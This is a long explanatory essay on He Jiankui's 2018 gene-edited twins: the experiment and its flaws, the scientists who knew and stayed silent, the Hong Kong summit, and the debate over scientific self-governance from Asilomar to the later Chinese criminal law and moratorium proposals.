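# He Jiankui, the 2018 Hong Kong genome editing summit and the limits of scientific self-governance

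## What happened at the Hong Kong summit, and who already knew?

He Jiankui (He is the family name) is a Chinese biophysicist who announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first children with edited genomes, twin girls whose edit was meant to make them resistant to HIV. The news broke just before the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing opened in Hong Kong, where He was due to speak. Scientists there and elsewhere condemned the work, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. His field relied heavily on scientific self-governance, in which researchers set and police their own limits through meetings, guidelines and reputation. About sixty people outside the project, including several leading scientists, knew or suspected what he was doing, and none made it public.

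### Editing embryos, and the guidance on it

Genome editing means changing DNA at a chosen place. The usual tool, CRISPR, has been in use since 2012. It combines an enzyme that cuts DNA with a short guide molecule that leads the enzyme to a matching sequence. When the cell repairs the cut, it often drops or adds a few letters of DNA, which can disable the gene. Somatic editing changes body cells in a patient already born, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. Heritable (or germline) editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos that will start a pregnancy, so the child's descendants can inherit the result.

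CRISPR commonly goes wrong in two ways. It may cut at an unintended place, which geneticists call an off-target edit. It may also edit the cells of an early embryo in different ways, or miss some of them, so that the child grows up with a mixture of genetically different cells, a condition called mosaicism. The organisers of the first international summit, held in Washington in December 2015, listed these two risks first in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). They called it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until researchers had resolved "the relevant safety and efficacy issues" and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". They wrote that no proposed use met these conditions and that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

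In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine moved the discussion from whether to allow clinical trials to how to conduct them. As the Hong Kong organisers later summarised it in the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018), the committee concluded that trials "might be permitted" after more peer-reviewed laboratory research, only for "compelling medical reasons" where patients had no reasonable alternative, and with "maximum transparency and strict oversight". The committee listed ten criteria and structures, but conceded that the criteria were "necessarily vague", since different societies would read them differently. The third document, published in July 2018 by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, described "circumstances in which heritable genome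 editing interventions should be permitted". Peter Mills of the council told the Hong Kong summit that those circumstances did not yet exist anywhere. The twins' mother was already pregnant by July 2018, so only the first two documents could have influenced the decision to begin.

In 2003, two Chinese ministries issued guidelines that ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo, but Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making sense of it all* that the guidelines were not legally binding.

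### The experiment

He Jiankui earned his doctorate at Rice University in Houston and did postdoctoral work at Stanford. In 2012 he moved to the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, where he founded Direct Genomics, a DNA-sequencing company. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, published in the journal Science, is the fullest account of what followed. Early in 2017 He spoke at a small meeting in California on the ethics of gene editing and said that creating edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later, on 7 March 2017, he applied for ethics approval to create edited humans.

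The application went to HarMoniCare, a private women's and children's hospital in Shenzhen. It described a plan to produce babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The form carries the signatures of seven members of the hospital's ethics committee, whose chair, Lin Zhitong, had once been a director of Direct Genomics. It is still unclear whether the approval was real. The hospital later said that it suspected forgery and that its committee had never met on the matter, and provincial investigators concluded that He had forged the review papers. Yet Lin had defended the project to the Associated Press before the scandal broke, saying, "We think this is ethical."

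Recruitment began the same month through Baihualin, an AIDS charity in Beijing. In every couple the man had HIV and the woman did not. On 10 June 2017 two couples came to SUSTech, where He and a postdoc took them through the consent forms in a meeting of about fifty minutes. Both couples agreed to take part, and six more followed. Marchione (2018), in *First gene-edited babies claimed in China*, reported that the forms called the project an "AIDS vaccine development" program. She also reported He's own figures, which cover seven couples. His team injected CRISPR into eggs at fertilisation, let the embryos grow for three to five days, and removed a few cells from each to check the result. The editing worked in 16 of 22 embryos. The team used 11 embryos in six attempts before one woman became pregnant with twins in the spring of 2018.

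The twins were born in October 2018, although early reports and He Jiankui's own manuscript said November. He Jiankui emailed a former adviser about the birth in mid-October. MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019), which printed parts of the manuscript with comments from four specialists, suggests that the false date may have been meant to hide the family's identity. A second woman in the trial was pregnant by the time of the summit, and a Chinese court later confirmed the birth of a third child.

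The edit was not necessary to protect the girls from their father's infection. Drugs kept the fathers' HIV suppressed, and the team also used sperm washing, which separates sperm from the fluid that can carry the virus. Fertility clinics had done this for almost two decades. The edit offered protection against catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid by much simpler means. The couples may also have agreed because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction and the trial offered free fertility treatment. According to the provincial investigators, He's team got round the rule by sending other people to take the blood tests.

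The results were poor even by the project's own goal of preventing HIV infection. CRISPR had altered both copies of CCR5 in one twin but only one copy in the other, and a person with one working copy can still catch HIV. The team knew this before transferring the embryo. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Marchione that this child had almost nothing to gain and still bore all the unknown risks. George Church of Harvard, one of the few scientists to defend the project's aim, inferred from the decision to transfer that embryo that the researchers cared more about testing the technique than about preventing disease.

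The first twin was not clearly protected either. Some people carry a natural mutation called CCR5 delta 32, which removes 32 letters of the gene, and people with two copies of it are highly resistant to HIV. He claimed in his manuscript to have reproduced this mutation, but the twins had new mutations that nobody had studied. Fyodor Urnov, a genome-editing scientist at Berkeley who reviewed the manuscript, noted that the team could have made the same edits in immune cells in a dish and exposed them to HIV while the embryos stayed in the freezer, but the team never ran this test. The DNA readouts also showed signs of mosaicism, which the text did not address. The team reported only one off-target edit, but it had looked in cells removed from the embryos, and those cells do not become part of the child. Lacking a working CCR5 gene also causes problems, including a higher risk of dying from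 flu.

All these data come from He, and no outside group has examined the children. He's own figures are enough to make the case against the experiment, even if the doubts about them are never settled.

### The circle of trust

Ryan Ferrell, an American publicist who worked for He, later listed about 60 people who had no part in the study but knew or suspected what was happening, and called them the "circle of trust." Some of them had heard only about what He hoped to do, while others had heard about a pregnancy.

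Michael Deem, He's doctoral adviser at Rice, was closest to the work and may have taken part in it. He Jiankui listed him as an author on the manuscript, and Deem sat in on the June 2017 consent meeting. Deem told Marchione that the participants were "absolutely" able to understand the risks. His lawyers later denied that he had met the parents of any edited child. Yu Jun, a prominent genome scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat next to Deem at that meeting. Yu told Science that he and Deem had been chatting about something else and that he had not known of any plan to implant embryos.

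Stephen Quake, the Stanford bioengineer who had supervised He's postdoctoral work, heard of the plan in August 2016. The New York Times' *Gene-Edited Babies* is based on his emails. Quake recalls calling the plan "a terrible idea" and, when He would not listen, telling him to get ethics approval and proper consent. He Jiankui sent him the approval in June 2017, news of the pregnancy in April 2018 and news of the birth in October. Quake replied to the April message, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" He did not tell He Jiankui to stop in any of the emails. Quake also passed the news to two senior scientists, whom the newspaper does not name. The first replied that he had assumed it had already happened. The second suggested that He present the work in Hong Kong.

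Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, advised Direct Genomics. In November 2017, He asked him about using CRISPR to stop HIV passing from parent to child. Mello says he took the conversation to be hypothetical. In April 2018, on the day He learned of the pregnancy, he sent Mello an email headed "Success!" Choi and Marchione (2019) printed Mello's reply in *US Nobelist was told of gene-edited babies, emails show*. Mello wrote that He was "risking the health of the child you are editing" and added, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Mello remained an adviser to the company until 6 December, after the scandal had broken.

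Others had business dealings with He. Bill Efcavitch, also an adviser to Direct Genomics, learned of the plans early, doubted that any pregnancy would last, and warned He about the danger to his career. In August 2017 He asked Steve Lombardi, a consultant, to find investors for a company in "genetic medical tourism". Lombardi thought the technique too crude to use safely, but he sounded out several investors before He withdrew in January 2018. John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, discussed opening a clinic in China with He in August 2018. Zhang later described the talks as academic and said he had nothing to do with the edited babies.

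Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician who had helped write the 2017 report, objected most sharply. He Jiankui met him in early 2018 and told him that an ethics panel had approved work in humans, and Porteus berated him for the better part of an hour. Science dates the meeting to January, but Porteus puts it in February in Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This*. Porteus assumed that he had changed He's mind and did not pursue the matter. But the trial was still running, and one transfer of an edited embryo had already failed. William Hurlbut, a physician and bioethicist at Stanford, had several long conversations with He from 2017 onwards. Hurlbut knew that He wanted to do the experiment and argued against it, but nobody told him that it had begun.

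Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, told He Jiankui early on that the idea "was nuts". He Jiankui, who kept detailed records of who supported him, told Jaenisch nothing more. Quake, who was more polite, received updates to the end. Private criticism therefore had the perverse effect of cutting off news to the people most likely to object.

Nobody reported He's work. Quake believed the hospital's ethics committee was in charge ("it's their responsibility to manage this"). Porteus and others said they did not know how to inform the authorities, according to Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement*. Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin who helped to lead the Hong Kong summit, also said it was unclear how anyone would have raised concerns. There was no international registry of such work, and no international body took complaints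 about it. Stanford's review found no misconduct by Quake, Porteus or Hurlbut.

Chen and colleagues think that those who knew still had a duty to report the experiment. They base this duty on professional codes, which oblige researchers to report suspected misconduct even when doing so may harm them. They do not rely on the general duty to prevent great harm at little risk to oneself, because informers in science can lose their reputation and collaborations. They also argue that silence made a difference, since publicity ended the experiment at once. That argument is persuasive for anyone who knew before the spring of 2018, but weaker for those who first heard when a woman was already pregnant, although an alarm then might still have prevented the third birth. A duty in a code is also of limited use to a scientist in California who has seen what looks like a signed approval from a hospital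 in Shenzhen, and Chen and colleagues accept that there was no obvious body to tell. Less obvious options included He's university, a Chinese ministry and the press.

### The summit

He Jiankui and Ferrell had planned to release a journal article and an exclusive Associated Press story together a month or two after the summit. The journal's rules disrupted that plan. *Nature*, to which He submitted the paper around 19 November, requires authors to register clinical trials, so He had added his to a public Chinese registry on 8 November, weeks after the twins were born. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, found the entry. His story, which Adams reprints with notes in *Storygram*, described tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks. It appeared on 25 November in the United States, which was early on 26 November in China. Within hours, the Associated Press had published its account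 of the twins and He had posted five videos defending the work.

The organisers were already on their way to Hong Kong. According to the National Academies' *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019), the official record of the meeting, the committee invited He because of his earlier research and had not known of any attempt at a pregnancy. That may be true of the committee as a body, but it is harder to maintain for each of its fourteen members. Porteus, one of the members, had heard the plan directly from He. Two unnamed sources told Science that He had also informed another member, the Guangzhou stem-cell scientist Pei Duanqing, of the implanted embryos some months earlier, and that Pei strongly criticised him. Pei declined to discuss it. A third member, the British geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge, recalled that several organisers had heard rumours about He's work on human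 embryos a month or so before; Greely quotes his account in *Book excerpt from CRISPR People*.

On 26 November the committee issued a first statement, which restated the 2017 and 2018 guidance and said that whether He had conformed to it "remains to be determined". That evening several organisers had dinner with him and pressed him to disclose everything. Charo asked whether he understood the principles in the two reports. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he answered. He had good reason to say so by then, so his answer is weak evidence of what he believed in March 2017. But it shows how easily a researcher could claim to have met the criteria by pointing to an approval form, signed consents and a disease he considered serious, when no one had the job of checking the claim.

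The organisers kept He on the programme but moved him to a separate slot. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, give scientific openness as the reason. On 28 November He spoke for twenty minutes before a packed hall and a very large online audience, and began by apologising for the leak. He then took forty minutes of questions from Lovell-Badge, Porteus and the floor about consent, secrecy, money and the easier ways to prevent HIV. In his answers he disclosed the second pregnancy and said that he felt proud.

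David Baltimore, the summit's chair, spoke next. A Nobel laureate, he had helped to organise the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety rules for their own work on recombinant DNA. Baltimore called the experiment irresponsible and medically unnecessary, and said there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community", which he attributed to "a lack of transparency". His later essay with Lovell-Badge suggests that he meant He's secrecy. But some sixty people had shared the secret, and the remark fits their conduct at least as well.

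The committee issued a statement at the end of the summit. The web version, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), is dated 28 November, while the printed record gives 29 November, the summit's last day. The time difference between Hong Kong and Washington probably explains the discrepancy.

Half of the statement condemns He's work. The committee called his claim "deeply disturbing", asked for an independent assessment, and found the procedure irresponsible whether or not the edits proved real. It criticized the inadequate medical reason, poor study design, failure to protect the participants, and lack of transparency. It wrote that clinical trials of heritable editing were still too risky to permit.

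In the other half, the committee wrote that "it is time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials," meaning the steps and standards by which a laboratory technique enters clinical trials. George Daley, dean of Harvard Medical School and a member of the committee, argued at the summit that if the difficult issues could be settled, a strict pathway might be essential to keep irresponsible work out. This argument has some merit. A rule that limited mosaicism, or required a test of the edited cells against HIV, would have disqualified He's embryos on grounds he could not have disputed. But such a rule stops only people who accept it or can be forced to follow it. The committee asked for "enforceable standards of professional behavior" but did not say who would enforce them.

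The second half also dropped the condition that would have been hardest to meet. In 2015 the organisers had made "broad societal consensus" a condition of going ahead. In 2018 the committee instead asked for "attention to societal effects" and observed that public acceptance would probably differ from country to country. It made this change, and told the rest of the field that trials were the goal, in the same week that it condemned one researcher for going first.

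He Jiankui had by then passed six checkpoints:

- **Ethics form (March 2017).** It carried seven signatures, whose authenticity remains in dispute.
- **Hospitals.** HarMoniCare was not among the four hospitals that He said supplied embryos or carried out the transfers, and some staff at those hospitals did not know what the research was.
- **Advisers (2016 to 2018).** Many objected and some encouraged him, but nobody reported him.
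- **Registry (November 2018).** The entry went up after the birth. The Chinese magazine Caixin reported that the registry had previously turned down an application over consent and transparency, according to Sixth Tone.
- **Journal (November 2018).** *Nature* first judged the paper worth sending to reviewers, and cancelled the review only after SUSTech disowned the work, as MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) recounts.
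- **Summit (November 2018).** The organisers gave him a place on the programme, and the press exposed him two days before he spoke.

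## Did self-governance fail to stop He, or help to produce him?

When David Baltimore said in Hong Kong that scientists had failed to regulate themselves, he assumed that self-regulation was the right approach. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine at Arizona State University, thinks self-regulation helped cause He Jiankui's experiment. Hurlbut's father, William, is the Stanford bioethicist who argued with He against the experiment. The dispute goes back to a conference in 1975 that scientists still cite as the model for meetings like the Hong Kong summit.

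### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into the cells of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause the experiments they considered most dangerous until the field could meet (Cernea Clark, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, 2025). The field met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) puts the attendance at 140 to 150, mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers, physicians, journalists and officials.

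The participants mainly feared an accident, such as a bacterium with a cancer gene escaping from a laboratory and settling in the human gut. They proposed containment, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Physical containment, in four levels from minimal to high, keeps the organism inside the laboratory. Biological containment, in three levels, uses host organisms that cannot survive outside it. Research resumed on these terms, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned them into official guidelines.

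The Asilomar organisers kept ethics and deliberate misuse off the agenda. The participants also left out the planned release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess it. GMWatch (2025), a campaign site, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the organisers had also excluded "human genetic intervention" and dealt with "the means, not the ends". An article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports that many people later concluded the conference had succeeded only because it was so narrow, but adds that a group dominated by scientists is too self-interested to settle the wider questions CRISPR raises.

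Senator Edward Kennedy objected at the time that the issues went far beyond the scientists' technical competence. "They were making public policy," he said. "And they were making it in private." Under threat of legislation, the scientists accepted a few public representatives on the NIH's advisory committee for recombinant DNA, and Congress passed no law.

### The critique before the births

Hurlbut developed his critique with Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, and Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin. In April 2015 a group of prominent biologists and ethicists called for a moratorium on germline editing. Four days later Hurlbut, Jasanoff and Saha replied in the Guardian with *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium* (2015), which asked for a richer public debate. They made the full argument that autumn in *CRISPR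 Democracy* (2015), three years before the twins became publicly known.

They argued that when scientists govern a technology, they begin by reducing it to the risks they know how to measure. Everyone else must then defer to them, because they know most about those risks, and people who object on other grounds appear to have misunderstood the science. By the time the public is consulted, the only question left is how to proceed safely. Their main evidence was the long fight over genetically modified crops, which involved boycotts, wrecked field trials and a World Trade Organization case. They saw it as the public reopening everything Asilomar had left out. They wanted a process that could return to its opening questions and could end in a decision not to proceed. They pointed to Germany, where 11 members of the national ethics council recommended in 2011 that genetic testing of IVF embryos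 be banned entirely.

The crops are weaker evidence than they look. Medical biotechnology came out of the same conference and, as the three concede, met with much more political acceptance. The three were also predicting public distrust, which is different from a researcher starting pregnancies in secret. They added the charge that the scientific community shared the blame for He only after the births, in a 2018 Washington Post article that Chen and colleagues cite. Hurlbut has since pressed that charge furthest. It concerns what caused one man's actions, so the history of crops cannot settle it.

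### From "whether" to "how"

Hurlbut accuses expert committees of replacing the question of whether to edit embryos with that of how to do it. Hurlbut collected the committees' own words in the slides for a 2019 talk, *Imperatives of Governance*. In December 2015 Baltimore asked how, "if at all", society wanted to use the new capability. In February 2017 Richard Hynes, the MIT biologist who co-chaired the committee behind that year's report, said that people had drawn a line against germline editing mostly because nobody could do it. By November 2018 the Hong Kong organisers were asking for a pathway to clinical trials.

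These quotations do show a drift, although Baltimore's "if at all" left the question open at the start. Hynes's account of the old line is doubtful. Hurlbut contrasts it with a clause of the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine, which forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of descendants and makes no exception for methods that become safe. The convention is legally binding in 29 countries, but not in China or the United States.

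Ethicists disagree about whether to ask first if germline editing is acceptable or how it could be done responsibly. *Gene Editing* (2021), published in the Hastings Center Report, argues that nobody can judge whether it is acceptable without a model of what responsible clinical use would look like. A commentary from The Hastings Center takes the opposite view and calls "how" a "downstream and derivative question". A detailed protocol makes a proposal easier to judge, but it also gives people a reason to go ahead. In Hong Kong, the organisers asked for such a protocol after they had stopped asking for broad consensus.

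Hurlbut's best support on this point comes from an unnamed person with HIV, whom he describes as a participant in the experiment. The speaker says that the couples were never misled and knew that drugs would let them have a healthy child, but that a drug "cannot cure prejudice". "We were coerced by society," the speaker adds. Reviewers who considered only mosaicism and off-target edits would not have asked why couples who could already have healthy children wanted the edit.

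### Did the 2017 report give He a licence?

Hurlbut told Science that the 2017 National Academies report, which left room for trials under strict conditions, had failed to draw a bright enough red line and had therefore "contributed to this". Hynes answered that it was "straining the facts" to find any licence for He in the report, since He had ignored its criteria and the committee had asked for government regulation as well as self-regulation. Alta Charo, who also served on the committee, asked whether anyone could believe He would have held back if the committee had called for a moratorium instead.

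The dates support Hynes and Charo. The provincial investigators, whom Chen and colleagues quote, found that He began organising a secret team in June 2016, and Stephen Quake heard of the plan that August. The report came out in February 2017, so it cannot have given He the idea. He applied for ethics approval within weeks of its release, so it may have encouraged him to go ahead. He later claimed to have met all the report's criteria, but he failed to meet at least two of them, openness and the lack of a reasonable alternative.

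The investigators published no evidence for their finding that He forged his ethics papers. If they were right, he knew he needed an approval and did not have one. Someone who believed the National Academies had licensed his work would have had little reason to forge an approval. China's own 2003 guidelines also support Charo. Their outright ban was not binding and did not stop him, and a clearer prohibition in an American report would have had no more force in Shenzhen.

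A clearer prohibition might have influenced the people around He more than He himself. Quake left the matter to the hospital's ethics committee, which made sense only if a committee could approve such an experiment. If everyone had understood that no committee could, the signed approval would have been a reason for alarm. Hurlbut's criticism of the report therefore explains why so many people kept quiet more convincingly than it explains why He went ahead.

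Baltimore still opposed fixed rules after the births. Hurlbut quotes him as saying in April 2019 that the science was moving so fast that "to make rules is probably not a good idea".

### Acting first

Hurlbut also argues that science rewards people who break a norm and succeed, citing in vitro fertilisation as one example. His main evidence is his interview with He on 26 December 2018, four weeks after the summit. In the extracts on Hurlbut's slides, He says that society will never reach a consensus by waiting. Once "one or a couple of scientists" have made a first healthy child, he says, science, ethics and law will speed up and make new rules. "So, I break the glass," he concludes. He also recalls a famous scientist, unnamed on the slides, telling him, "Don't worry about the ethics, in five years, ten years, everything will change."

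This is weak testimony about what He was thinking in 2017. By the time of the interview he had lost his reputation and had a strong motive to present himself as a pioneer whom society had forced to act. The story also suited the views of the scholar interviewing him, and nobody else has confirmed the famous scientist's remark. At around the same time, He gave a different account of himself in an email to William Hurlbut, which Science quotes, writing that he had "pushed too quickly" without the necessary dialogue with regulators, scientists and the public.

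Documents from before the scandal are more useful, and they partly support Hurlbut. In his ethics application of March 2017, He promised the greatest achievement since IVF and noted that IVF had won a Nobel Prize. In July 2017, when his own trial was already running, he told a CRISPR meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that germline editing was "going to happen in the near future". He also urged caution, because one failure "may kill the entire field". He evidently hoped for the kind of acclaim IVF eventually received, and he believed somebody would soon be first.

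It is less clear that he learned this from the scientific elite. In *Decoding the CRISPR-baby stories* (2021), Hurlbut points to a remark a senior American scientist made at the closed meeting in California in January 2017, which Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, had organised with William Hurlbut. But He's team had already been working since June 2016. Chen and colleagues describe strong incentives inside China, where the state promoted "world firsts" and assessed universities on how well they turned research into economic growth. The People's Daily website celebrated the twins as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article as condemnation spread. He could have expected rewards at home whatever American scientists thought.

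Doudna puts the turning point earlier than the 2017 report. She told *Science* that germline editing became inevitable in 2015, "when the first person started working with human embryos using CRISPR", and that the question since then had been how it would happen. Hurlbut rejects this reasoning and lists the belief that there is "no going back" among false imperatives. Cloning is a good counterexample. Peter Mills (2019), in *Three Venues for Discussing Human Gene Editing*, recalls that scientists who cloned human embryos for research could have tried to produce a cloned baby by taking one more step, transferring the embryo to a woman, and that nobody seems to have taken it. Mills suspects this is because hardly anyone wanted a clone. Many people want a child with a particular genetic advantage, so Doudna may prove right about editing, but laboratory work alone did not make the births inevitable.

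### Who counts as a rogue?

Hurlbut thinks the word "rogue" is convenient for the leaders of the field. If they merely "failed to see the rogue among the responsible", he told Science, they remain "on the right side of history". George Church made a similar point, saying He Jiankui "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'".

In his 2019 slides Hurlbut went further and wrote, "Self-governing science is rogue science." Scientists usually use "rogue" for someone who breaks the profession's rules, but Hurlbut means anyone who makes a decision for society without society's authority. Changing what people inherit affects everyone, so on his view a profession that decides by itself to do it lacks that authority, however carefully it follows its own rules. This is a stronger form of Kennedy's objection, and it is hard to answer as an argument about who should decide. But it does not explain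 He's conduct, because other laboratories edited human embryos under the same arrangements and are not known to have started a pregnancy. The slogan also puts a committee that publishes its criteria in the same class as a researcher who forges an approval.

Calling He a rogue does not have to excuse anyone else. On the day He spoke in Hong Kong, three campaigners released the Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018), which condemned his "rogue actions" and asked governments and the United Nations for enforceable moratoria. The campaigners wrote that the organisers of the 2015 summit had meant to reassure the public that scientists could regulate themselves, and that He had broken the condition of broad consensus on which this reassurance depended. More than 130 people and 14 organisations signed. Frahm and Doezema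 (2019), in *Are scientists' reactions to 'CRISPR babies' about ethics or self-governance?*, were more suspicious of the condemnations. When the director of the NIH accused He of flouting "international ethical norms", they asked who had decided those norms.

Mills, who worked on genome editing for the Nuffield Council, gave nearly the opposite diagnosis to Hurlbut's. He argued that because CRISPR was so easy to use, the first person to edit a baby was likely to come from the fringes of science and to be "not strongly socialized into the global scientific elite". In 1975 it was just about possible to fit everyone who could use recombinant DNA into one conference centre, but by 2018 far too many people could use CRISPR for that. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) much the same about how small the field was in 1975.

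He Jiankui only partly fits this description. Doudna remembered him as having published little or nothing on genome editing. But he had trained at Rice and Stanford, held a place in China's prestigious Thousand Talents programme and counted a Nobel laureate among his company's advisers. He also knew the field's norms well enough to recite them to some of its leaders five weeks before he applied for permission to do work that broke them. If he was poorly socialised, it was because he did not feel bound by those norms, and more contact with leading scientists might not have changed that. Mills later moved closer to Hurlbut's view, writing with Chen and colleagues in 2021 that it "would be convenient to cast He Jiankui as rogue or maverick".

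### The global observatory

Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed their remedy in *Nature* in March 2018, a month before He learned of the first pregnancy. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018) describes the plan as an international network of scholars and organisations, similar to those for human rights and climate change. It would collect information from scattered sources, draw attention to neglected views and let society's priorities, rather than the research programme, set the agenda. Brokowski remarks that many scientists had already asked for more public input.

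Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut founded the Global Observatory for Genome Editing in 2020 and launched it with online meetings that September. In 2023 it held an event on social justice near the third international summit in London. Its largest effort so far was its own summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 21 to 23 May 2025. The national science academies had run the first three summits and concentrated on technical matters. The Center for Genetics and Society, whose associate director spoke at the Cambridge summit, reported in *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns* that scientific talks were in the minority there. Theologians, lawyers, disability scholars and campaigners filled most of the programme, although ASU News' *ASU to co-host international summit on genome editing* (2025) also listed the scientists George Church and George Daley as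 speakers.

The *CRISPR Journal* published 18 essays to accompany the meeting. *Introducing Perspectives from the Global Observatory for Genome Editing* (Moses, Hurlbut and colleagues, 2025) notes that some contributors firmly opposed heritable editing while others wanted wider access to genome editing. The organisers closed by calling for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. It would begin with questions of dignity and the common good, re-examine who benefits from innovation and who bears its risks, widen the questions open for debate, and reconsider the limits of research. The signatories of the longer version of their statement, *A Reset for Bioethics*, included Peter Mills and Matthew Porteus, who had berated He in 2018.

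The observatory could hardly have stopped He. Its stated work is to collect, analyse and convene. It does not inspect clinics, license trials or investigate complaints, so Porteus would have had no more reason to call it than anyone else. Chen and colleagues propose something closer to what Porteus lacked, an international mechanism for reporting unethical experiments. The observatory's founders are trying to change what ambitious scientists regard as progress, which might have influenced He ten years earlier. He attended one discussion of ethics before he began, at the California meeting in January 2017, and it did not deter him. That meeting was small and closed, so it is weak evidence of how a broader one would have affected him.

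### Asilomar again, 2025

In January 2025 Hurlbut returned to the theme of trust in *Taking responsibility*, an article in *Science*. He argues that Asilomar's real legacy was a style of self-regulation rather than any particular rule. In his view, this style can win the public's acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but it eventually breeds distrust.

A month later some 300 people from 25 countries came to the same conference centre for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Its lead organiser, the historian Luis Campos, said that people remember 1975 in three competing ways: as responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of research, or as an elite's attempt to escape regulation. The organisers tried to answer the last complaint by bringing in social scientists, artists, Indigenous organisations and sixty younger delegates,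 and by taking up bioweapons, which the 1975 organisers had ruled out. The other themes were artificial intelligence in biology, synthetic cells, the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory, and the future of biotechnology in general, but heritable editing was not a separate theme.

The participants produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only about a tenth of those attending. Making Science Public argues that these differed in kind from the single statement scientists issued in 1975. That statement committed the scientists to restrictions, which the NIH could turn into official guidelines. An entreaty asks other people to act and commits nobody who signs it, so a regulator has nothing to adopt. The greater variety of participants made agreement harder, but the organisers had also chosen not to require a common position. Joff Silberg, a synthetic biologist at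 Rice who attended, called the meeting "the first leg of a relay race" and told Cernea Clark that some participants were frustrated not to have got further.

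## What rules followed, and have they held?

China imprisoned He Jiankui and then made what he had done a crime. Elsewhere, scientists and international bodies issued several sets of non-binding recommendations. There have been no credible reports of another edited child since the third was born, but by 2026 American companies were openly working towards creating one.

### The trial in Shenzhen

The Chinese authorities suspended He's research on 29 November 2018, the day after his talk in Hong Kong, and SUSTech dismissed him the following January. On 30 December 2019 the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The court also convicted two colleagues. Zhang Renli, who worked at a medical academy and hospital in Guangdong, received two years in prison and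 a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin Jinzhou, an embryologist at SUSTech, received a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan. Some accounts say Zhang also received 18 months, but Xinhua, the state news agency, reported two years on the day of the verdict.

The judges found that the three men had acted for fame and profit, had no licence to practise medicine, had forged ethics papers, and had misled doctors into unknowingly transferring edited embryos. All three pleaded guilty. The court heard the case in private to protect the families, so the evidence for the forgery never became public.

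Prosecutors used the charge of unlicensed medical practice because no Chinese statute made it a crime to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A licensed doctor who had done the same thing might have had a defence. The non-binding guidelines of 2003 allowed research on embryos in a dish for up to 14 days after fertilisation and ruled out implanting them, but a clinic that ignored the guidelines risked little more than a warning or a small fine. The court could sentence He to at most three years unless prosecutors showed that a patient had suffered serious harm.

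The National People's Congress closed this gap in 2020. Article 1009 of the new Civil Code requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and not to endanger health, offend against ethics or harm the public interest, but it doesn't ban editing. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal where the circumstances are serious. The penalty is up to three years in prison, or up to seven in especially serious cases. Laboratory research remains legal. Anyone who repeated He's experiment in China today would be committing a crime, even with medical qualifications and a hospital committee's approval.

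### Moratorium or deterrence?

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on all clinical use of heritable editing. Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause before Asilomar, was one of them. They wanted governments to commit to the moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years, while laboratory research continued. After that a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, took part in about two years of international consultation, and found a good medical reason and broad agreement among its own people. The proposal brought back the requirement for societal consensus, which the Hong Kong organisers had dropped four months earlier.

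Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, strongly backed the proposed moratorium, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes stem-cell scientists as divided. Jennifer Doudna was a notable critic, according to *Gene Editing*. Opponents could point out that every expert body already advised against clinical use and many countries banned it. A voluntary promise would add nothing to those bans and would not restrain someone prepared to work in secret.

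That objection holds for He himself, but a moratorium declared by governments might have alarmed the people he told, such as Stephen Quake. Governments never adopted one, so the proposal is not binding.

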